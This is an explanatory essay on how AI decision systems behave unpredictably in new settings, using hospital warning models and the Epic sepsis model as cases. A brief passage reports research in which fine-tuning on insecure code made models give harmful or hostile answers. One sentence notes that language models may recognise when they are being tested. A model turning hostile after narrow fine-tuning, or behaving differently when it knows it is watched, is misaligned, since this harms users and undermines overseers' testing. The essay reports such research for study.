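# Technological Uncertainty as an Ethical Risk in AI Decision Making, and How It Is Managed

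## What technological uncertainty means in AI decision making

In AI decision making, technological uncertainty means not knowing how an AI system will behave, or what effects it will have, under untested conditions. Banks use AI systems to judge loan applicants, hospitals use them to spot patients in danger, and some companies run self-driving taxis. Developers test such a system on one set of people or roads, and then someone deploys it on another. Nobody knows whether the test results hold there until someone checks, and meanwhile the system affects people who often had no say in its use.

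In *Ethical Risk Factors and Mechanisms in Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, Guan, Dong and Zhao (2022) named technological uncertainty, incomplete data and management errors as main sources of ethical risk in AI decision making. They drew the list from published articles and reports and did not observe systems at work.

### What counts as an AI decision

In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission explains how the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system. The definition covers outputs that are predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In practice, this includes models that score a borrower's chance of repaying a loan, recommend a treatment to a doctor, drive a car, or act on a computer by sending messages or making purchases.

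A score can count as a decision even though a person still has to act on it. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered credit scores that SCHUFA, a German company, sells to banks. It held that a score is an automated decision, which EU data protection law prohibits in principle, in so far as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The ruling binds only in data protection law, but asking how people use a score is useful well outside it. If a nurse checks only the patients whom a program flags, a missing flag works as a decision not to check.

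A system does not have to run without people, either. On the Commission's reading, a system has some independence even if a person enters every input by hand, as long as nobody specifies the output. The Commission leaves certain systems outside the Act, including some that use long-established methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for estimating the chance of an event. This legal boundary makes no difference to technological uncertainty, because a simple formula fitted to one hospital's records can fail in another hospital just as a large neural network can.

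### From a model to a system in use

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. It mostly learns its rules through training instead of having developers write them by hand. In supervised learning, a common method, developers assemble examples labelled with the right answers, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. In the Commission's example of a spam filter, people label old e-mails as spam or not spam, the program finds patterns that separate the two, and the filter then sorts new mail. A hospital can build a warning model the same way from old patient records, each marked with whether the patient later got worse. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training and count how often it is right.

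The system is everything that people build around the model to make it usable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In a hospital, the system would include the feed of measurements from the bedside, the threshold that triggers an alarm, and the screen that displays it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, define an AI system more broadly. They treat it as sociotechnical, meaning that it includes the software, the people who affect it or are affected by it, and the rules and professional norms they follow. A test of the model alone therefore leaves much of the system untested. For example, if two wards receive identical alarms but one answers them in two minutes and the other in forty,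 their systems differ under this broader definition.

Deployment means putting a system to real use. Bengio and colleagues include a developer's own internal use, so a system can start to affect people before any customer has seen it. Developers keep updating systems after deployment, and some systems continue to learn while in use, so the same input can later produce a different output. The version running a year later may therefore differ from the one that passed testing.

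Models are usually tested on the assumption that the training and test data contain a fixed set of categories, or a fixed spread of values, and that nothing else exists. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls this the closed set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs will label a horse "cat" or "dog" unless its designers have provided for unknown cases. More generally, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the standard mathematics of supervised learning takes test cases to follow the same distribution as the training cases, though real-world cases need not. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before deployment often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. They cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave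 clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

### Risk and uncertainty

Every model makes mistakes, but technological uncertainty means more than a known error rate. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the distinction that most later writers start from. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn but knows roughly how many will, so, as Knight puts it, losses can become fixed costs. With uncertainty, nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unlike any other.

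Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He wrote that the distinction makes no practical difference to someone facing a single case, and that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them. His account of what prediction requires is more useful for AI. To predict what a thing will do, one must know what kind of thing it is and what circumstances it is in, and assume that things of the same kind behave alike in similar circumstances.

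An AI model's test result is a statistic about the test cases as a group. Applying it in a new place assumes that the new cases are of the same kind and that the circumstances are similar enough. If someone has checked that assumption, the model's errors are a risk in Knight's sense, and an organisation can plan for them. Otherwise, the figure describes only the place where the model was tested, even though it is still reported to the nearest percentage point.

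Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why AI is prone to technological uncertainty. There is little historical record to draw on, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and a model's inner structure comes from fitting numbers to data, so even its developers have no blueprint for predicting what it will do. They add that observing a model's outputs in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour in other environments. Their paper focuses on the most advanced systems. A small hospital model is easier to inspect, but laboratory testing has the same limitation for it.

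Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman, who did not believe it was valid and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that calculating such probabilities first requires a list of the possibilities. They borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could state the probability of its invention, because describing the event would have meant inventing the wheel. Friedman seems right that a manager can always be pressed into naming a number, but that does not show the number has a sound basis.

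Lawyers and safety engineers use "risk" in a specialized sense. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Touzet and colleagues adopt much the same definition. This works well when someone can estimate both. Under technological uncertainty, there is no sound way to estimate the probability, and a risk assessment that uses the test figure instead will look complete when it isn't.

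### Ethical risk

Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that a stakeholder fails in one or more ethical responsibilities towards another stakeholder. By this definition, unpredictability alone is not an ethical risk. Stakeholders are the people and groups who can affect the system or be affected by its use. For a robotaxi, they include the developer, the passenger, the regulator and the pedestrian. A person is "at ethical risk" when they depend on decisions about the system made by someone who may fail them.

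Earlier definitions of ethical risk were based on harm. A British standard on the ethical design of robots, which Douglas and colleagues discuss, defines it as the probability of damage to psychological, social or environmental well-being. They object that people can be wronged without being harmed. Someone who drives recklessly through a town and hits nobody has done no damage, but may still have wronged the people on the pavement. A definition based on responsibilities covers such conduct whether or not it causes damage.

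Responsibilities also depend on position. Douglas and colleagues distinguish between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, though one person can hold several of these positions. For example, hospital managers decide whether to install a warning model, while patients stand to benefit from it and are exposed to its failures. Douglas and colleagues assume that only human beings are moral agents, so on their account the model holds no responsibility and is not to blame for a death it causes.

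Unlike risk as Knight defined it, ethical risk in this sense does not require known probabilities. A hospital can fail its patients by ignoring a known miss rate or by never finding out what the rate is.

### Twenty hospitals

This example and its numbers are invented. A group of 20 hospitals admits 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500 deteriorate, meaning they become dangerously ill and need urgent treatment. The group buys a model that reads pulse, blood pressure and similar measurements and raises an alarm when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. The developer tested it in other hospitals, where it caught 80% of the patients who deteriorated and raised false alarms for 10% of the others. In this group it catches only 50%, with the same false-alarm rate, but nobody knows this at the start.

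| Each month | Expected from the test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 500 |
| Caught in advance | 400 | 250 |
| Missed | 100 | 250 |
| False alarms (10% of 9,500) | 950 | 950 |
| All alarms | 1,350 | 1,200 |

The model misses 250 patients a month where the managers expected 100. Over a year the difference comes to 1,800 people.

Bad luck cannot explain the 250 missed patients. If the model caught each of the 500 deteriorating patients with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, the number missed each month would have a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 9. It would fall between 82 and 118 in roughly 95 months out of 100. Knight called this kind of variation risk, and a hospital can staff for it. But 250 is nearly 17 standard deviations above the expected 100. The managers' arithmetic was correct, but they had placed their patients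 in the wrong group.

A manager who followed Friedman would do somewhat better. Suppose that before the launch she thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will work as tested and a 30% chance that it will catch only half of the patients. Her expected number of missed patients a month is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 250 = 145. This is more cautious than 100 and might persuade her to keep extra nurses on. But neither possibility would produce about 145 misses a month, and the probabilities are her opinion, not based on a series of similar launches. She also had to think of the 50% case before she could include it.

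Ward staff would have trouble noticing, because a missed patient sets off no alarm. They could see the total number of alarms, but in a single hospital it would fall only from about two and a quarter a day to about two. Anyone who noticed the drop could as easily conclude that patients were healthier that month.

A patient the model misses may still come to no harm, because a nurse may notice the problem on her round. Getting 250 early warnings a month is better than having no model, provided that staff keep watching patients as closely as before. But if the group has cut back its night rounds because it was counting on 400 warnings, patients may be worse off than they would be without the model.

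Why does a model that caught 80% of such patients in one place catch 50% in another? If the managers switch it on without checking it, do they wrong all their patients, even those who come to no harm? How much of the managers' ignorance is about the data, how much is about the model, and how much is about the way the hospitals work? Perhaps the model could flag the patients for whom its output is least reliable, so that a nurse can assess them instead. Perhaps someone could have predicted the 50% rate before the launch, or discovered it by starting with two hospitals instead of 20. Once all 20 are using the model, how many months of records would it take to detect the shortfall? Who would then have the authority and the duty to turn the model off?

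## How a tested system comes to behave differently in new conditions

The warning model caught 80% of deteriorating patients in the developer's hospitals but catches only 50% in the hospital group that bought it. This can happen even if the developer made no mistake in the test, because a test score is an average over a particular set of cases and can change when the cases are different.

### What a test score measures

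To score a model, developers choose a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong output. For the warning model, the loss could be 1 for every deteriorating patient it misses and 0 for every one it catches. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the standard formula for the quantity that a test estimates:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

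Here f is the model, X is an input such as a set of bedside measurements, Y is what happened to the patient, and ℓ is the loss. P is the distribution of cases, or how often each combination of input and outcome occurs, and E is the average over that distribution. Developers estimate R by averaging the loss over the held-back cases, picked at random from P. With enough of these cases, the estimate is good and works as a guarantee about the model's average performance on future cases from P.

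The guarantee does not extend to any other distribution. Suppose the warning model catches 95% of deteriorating patients under 75 but only 35% of older ones. In the developer's hospitals, three quarters of the patients who deteriorated were under 75, so the average loss was 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.20, which corresponds to the 80% catch rate. In the new group, only a quarter of the patients who deteriorate are under 75, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.50. The model works as well for each age group as it did before, but a larger share of the deteriorating patients are now 75 or older, and it misses most of those.

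A developer who reported the two age groups separately would have exposed this problem. But nobody can split the results by every feature that might matter, and some kinds of patient may be missing from the test altogether, so the model could fail on all of them without affecting the score. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition for algorithms that diagnose skin lesions from images. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on images like those it was built for and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of real clinics. It did particularly badly on diagnoses absent from the training data.

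The formula also assumes that f is the same in the test and in use, which may not hold for recent language models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides distribution shift into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, according to which part of the distribution changes.

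In covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. The age example fits this description if an 80-year-old with given measurements is in the same danger in both places. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death within two weeks. A model built on patients from academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but one built on patients from community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones.

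Some of the Toronto shifts came from the staff's habits rather than from the patients. When one hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, the model got worse for several groups of patients. For those with respiratory disease, its AUC (area under the curve) fell by 0.12. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a different blood test, one for heart damage.

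In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before. Suppose 200 of the group's 10,000 monthly patients deteriorated, instead of 500. A model working as tested would still catch 80% of them, or 160, and would raise false alarms for 10% of the other 9,800, or 980. About 14% of its alarms would then be genuine, compared with 30% when 500 patients deteriorate. Nurses might well stop trusting the model. But label shift alone does not change the catch rate, so it cannot explain a fall from 80% to 50%.

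Concept shift is a change in what an input means. Suppose that many patients in the new hospitals take beta blockers, a common type of heart drug that slows the pulse, and that the model receives no information about medicines. A pulse of 90 that was harmless in most of the developer's patients may now be a sign of trouble. This could also produce a 50% catch rate, so the managers could not tell from the rate alone whether the cause was concept shift or age. More records of older patients from the developer's own hospitals might help if the cause is age, but if the meaning of a pulse has changed, the developer needs records from the new hospitals.

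How measurements relate to illness can differ even between wards of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* covers nine services at a single institution and examines sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Differences in patient numbers may explain part of that gap, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results. Scores based on fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables were less strongly associated with sepsis, while machine learning models were more stable.

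Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used records from a Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's records to predict death in hospital, then tested them on the records from all the other years. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital replaced its system of about 13,000 diagnosis and procedure codes with one of about 68,000. The switch coincided with worse performance even though the researchers had grouped both sets of codes into the same broad chapters. A change in how a hospital records its patients can therefore affect a model much as a change in the patients would.

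Most models lose some accuracy when they are used in a new setting. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on external data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, which would be enough to turn a good model into a mediocre one. The rest lost less or nothing, so a buyer cannot assume that a model will either fail or succeed in a new setting.

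### Shortcuts

A model is especially fragile if it relies on a shortcut, a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer both in the training images and in test images from the same source, and a model that ignored it would have scored lower. But if a doctor consults the model before forming her own opinion, she has not yet marked the lesion, and the model cannot use the ink as a clue.

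Newer and much larger models take shortcuts too. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of openly available models on multiple-choice questions that require interpreting a medical image. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate, because a patient's history can point to a diagnosis. Relying on the wording of the answer options is harder to justify. In 306 questions, the correct answer was longer or more specific than the others, and accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when the researchers evened out the options.

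Wang and colleagues argue that a single score mixes several ways of reaching the answer, only some of which will be available in a clinic. For example, a model can choose the most detailed of four options on a test, but a radiologist's question doesn't come with options. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the models ignore images.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a similar test of six commercial and open models. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89% with images and 67.56% without. Models that a buyer would have thought interchangeable from their scores with images had sharply different scores without them.

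### Equal scores, different models

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues gave a general explanation for why a tested system can behave differently in new conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test. Nothing in the process favors one of these models over the others, so the one it returns is more or less arbitrary.

Suppose that in the developer's hospitals, deteriorating patients nearly always have both a fast pulse and fast breathing. A model that relies on pulse and a model that relies on breathing would then get the same test score. In a hospital where many patients take beta blockers, which slow the pulse, the pulse model would miss many deteriorating patients that the breathing model would catch. The developer could not have determined from the test data which model she had.

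To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large.

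The researchers found the same pattern in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed alike on the standard test but varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. There were only 287 of these pictures, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. The contrast was starker for a language model. Its copies scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same, but the correlation between their gender-occupation associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

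Underspecification adds to the uncertainty caused by distribution shift because models trained on the same data can fail in different ways. A hospital therefore can't reliably predict how a product will fail from another hospital's experience with a similar one, or even from how the developer's previous version failed.

Larger models may be less affected by the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again, while those of the smallest never did. Models still agreed less on rare words, for which they had seen fewer examples, than on common ones. Average agreement on ordinary text is also weak evidence of agreement on unusual cases, which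 matter most after conditions change.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented gap between a developer's performance figures and a hospital's involves a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes for each patient, with which patients later developed sepsis.

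Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of these cases (1,709), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients to whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, so its alerts rarely identified a patient whom staff were not already treating. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

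In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the tool's lower accuracy to how Epic labelled its training data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

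Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new set of patients and a new definition of the outcome, and the study does not show how much each contributed. Later work gives a rough idea of how much the definition can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient encounters in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. That spread of 0.09 is smaller than the 2021 gap of between 0.13 and 0.20. If the older model was about as sensitive to definitions, the change in definition would explain only part of the gap.

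Epic released the second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had retrained it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with what Epic had reported. It beat the original at every site, where the original's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The differences between sites remain large, however. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need an alert threshold of 14 and another would need 37, so the same threshold could yield very different alerts at different hospitals.

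A model's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston, without local retraining. When they judged each patient by the highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether the current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.62. The hourly figure is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to alerts as they come. But it is probably not typical of the product. In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for predictions over eight hours, using a retrained model and a somewhat different method.

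### Language models and agents

Everything above applies to a fixed formula that reads a few measurements. Language models add further ways for behaviour to change. They usually write by assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model is right in 90% of test cases, each tried once. It might fail one time in ten on every patient, in which case asking again could expose an error. Or it might always fail on the same tenth of patients, and asking again would only repeat the error. To tell these possibilities apart, testers must run each case many times, as Wang and colleagues did with 20 runs of each original and edited question per model.

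Updates can also change how a system behaves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it without customers installing anything, so they may not know it has changed. Even a better model can cause trouble if the system around it stays the same. For example, if an update changes the scale of a risk score, a hospital that keeps its old alarm threshold will get far more or far fewer alarms.

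Customers also change models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same kind of change by fine-tuning models, including very small ones, on bad medical advice.

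These researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, which ordinary fine-tuning would rarely use. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model for one task will naturally test it on that task, and so would miss changes in its other behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning has a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues report an argument that fine-tuned models with the same test loss can behave very differently on real tasks, which is another example of underspecification.

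An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, also changes its own surroundings. Each action helps determine the next input, so P depends on f in the formula for the test score. An agent that deletes the wrong file early in a task may spend the rest of it in a situation that no tester thought to create.

Slower systems can alter their surroundings too. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, discuss banks, which never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan. A model trained on a bank's records learns only about accepted applicants, and it stays most uncertain about groups the bank has historically excluded. Hospitals have a similar problem. If a model's alarm brings a nurse in time and the patient recovers, the record may show a patient who did not deteriorate.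 Retraining the model on such records could teach it that the measurements that triggered its best alarms are harmless.

### Many copies of one model

When 20 hospitals use the same model, they share its faults. The manager in the first section thought there was a 30% chance that the model would catch only half of the deteriorating patients. If each hospital had instead bought a different model, each with an independent 30% chance of failing this way, the expected number of missed patients would still be 145 a month. But about six of the 20 models would fail, and the total would usually be between about 115 and 175, ignoring ordinary monthly variation. The chance that all 20 would fail together would be 0.3 to the power of 20, or about one in 29 billion, compared with 30% when the hospitals share one model and one cause of failure.

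Engineers call this correlated failure. Averages don't show it, because the expected loss is the same in both arrangements. It matters most when the hospitals depend on one another. A hospital overwhelmed by emergencies can send patients to its neighbours, unless they are overwhelmed too. Robotaxis have the same weakness. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

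A single event can change how a model behaves in many places, as happened when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's original sepsis model before and after each health system's first case. Within three weeks, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts were probably right, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied at smaller ones, so copies of the same model can behave differently if their patients differ enough.

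Using one model everywhere has the advantage that a fault found at one hospital is a warning to all the others, but only if somebody passes the warning on and the others act on it. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

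## Why not knowing how a system will behave is a moral problem

Most of the hospital group's patients never deteriorate, so the warning model cannot miss them, and some of those it does miss recover anyway. But if the managers switched the model on without checking it, they may still have wronged all these patients. Several arguments support this view, but each faces a serious reply.

### Imposing a risk

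Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it alone, and it holds. Hardly anyone believes that the good outcome makes her decision right, since she still gambled with other people's safety.

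Professional risk analysts judge a decision by its expected results. They multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, add up the results, and accept the risk if the total benefits are greater. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, objects that this total leaves out who runs the risk and who gains from it. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman can stop the leak, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion immediately afterwards. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. By the standard method, the repairman should be sent, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

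He therefore starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. If he is correct, the managers need to justify switching on the model for all 10,000 patients, whatever happens to them later.

But everything people do puts others at some risk. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. Hansson accepts that a right against every such risk would make society impossible. Exempting small probabilities does not help either. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a tradition that forbids stealing even a penny has no principled place to set a cut-off for risk. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so one patient could keep the warning model off a ward where thirty others wanted it.

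Hansson's solution is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Requiring only that somebody gain more than the exposed person loses would let some people exploit others. But it would be too much to demand that every risk benefit the person who bears it, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. She can still benefit from the system as a whole, since she may drive too, and people who live near one factory may use the products of another.

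This removes the veto, but the managers must still justify using the model. A defender of road traffic can cite accident figures and the benefits of driving. Managers who have not checked the model don't know whether it makes their patients better or worse off, so they cannot show that it benefits anyone. If it does turn out well, they were lucky in the same way as the engineer.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary and leaves open what counts as fair and how large the "system" is. If the system is all of modern medicine, almost any device would satisfy the rule, because nearly everyone benefits from modern medicine. The rule constrains the managers only if they compare their patients' prospects with and without the model.

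### Who bears the uncertainty

A developer knows least about how well a model works for people who are rare in the test data. Suppose she tested the warning model on 1,000 deteriorating patients, 20 of whom had a rare blood disorder, and it caught 80% of both the 20 and the other 980. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is about 17.5 percentage points for the 20 patients and about 2.5 points for the 980. A single figure of 80% is therefore much less informative for patients with the disorder than for everyone else.

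Small groups are even less informative about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change our estimate of a system's failure rate. If a system harms either 1% or 0.5% of people, and both rates initially seem equally likely, 138 harmless trials make the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one. By the same formula, 20 harmless trials make it only 1.1 times as likely. Kaur's trials are prompts given to language models, but the arithmetic also applies to patients.

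People who are rare in the test data may be common where the model is used. Patients aged 75 and over made up only a quarter of those who deteriorated in the developer's hospitals, but they account for about 244 of the 250 patients the model misses each month in the new group. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a scientific contest to predict people's life outcomes and similarly concludes that we should expect large subgroups for which such models consistently do badly.

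A better average can even leave one group worse off. Suppose that nurses on night rounds give early warning of 60% of deteriorating patients of every age, and that managers plan to replace the rounds with the model. With the developer's mix of patients, the rounds would catch 300 out of 500 and the model would catch 400. But among the 125 older patients, the model would catch only 44, compared with 75 for the rounds. Adding up benefits and risks favours the model, but Hansson's rule does not unless the older patients get something in return. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, also recommends looking for troubling combinations of roles. Here the managers make the decision and benefit from the savings without bearing the risk.

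A defender of the model can reply that doctors knew little about unusual patients long before AI, because they see few of them. Everyone is unusual in some respect, so no test can cover every group equally well. To measure the catch rate for the blood disorder as precisely as for the majority, the developer would need 980 deteriorating patients who have it. With ordinary sampling, she would have to test 49,000 deteriorating patients to find that many. Waiting for those results would deprive people with the disorder of a model that might help them.

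The reply is right that equal certainty is impossible. But the developer could seek out extra patients from small groups and publish the margin of error for each group, and the managers could keep the night rounds for patients about whom the test provides little information. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* warns that knowledge about populations may not justify actions directed at individuals. That warning applies especially to someone whose group was barely represented in the population studied.

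### How sure is sure enough

The managers also had to decide whether the developer's evidence was good enough to act on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that any such decision is partly a moral one. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

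For an alarm, it is possible to calculate what "strong enough" means. Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- with an alarm: (1 − p) × F
- without an alarm: p × M

Raising the alarm is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranging this gives a threshold, p*, above which the alarm should sound:

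p* = F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have downsides too. He points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out a person's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with a 10% risk would get no further attention at his threshold, but would at a threshold of 5%. *Evaluating clinical utility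 of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, so a developer who sets one threshold for 20 hospitals is making this value judgment for all of them.

All this assumes that p is correct. Suppose the model scores a patient at 3% when her true risk is 8%. With a threshold of 5%, no alarm sounds and she misses treatment she should have had. Of 100 patients like her, eight would deteriorate. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19, sounding no alarms would cause 152 units of harm, and sounding alarms for all of them would cause 92. Based on the model's scores, however, the staff would expect only 57 units without alarms and 97 with them, so they would make the wrong decision by following a sound rule. The same error might do no harm elsewhere on the scale, since a patient scored at 23% whose true risk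 is 28% gets an alarm either way.

Under the same weights, 19 false alarms are as bad as one missed patient, so the whole group's 950 false alarms a month are as bad as 50 missed patients. The managers expected a total burden equivalent to 150 missed patients a month, but the actual burden is equivalent to 300.

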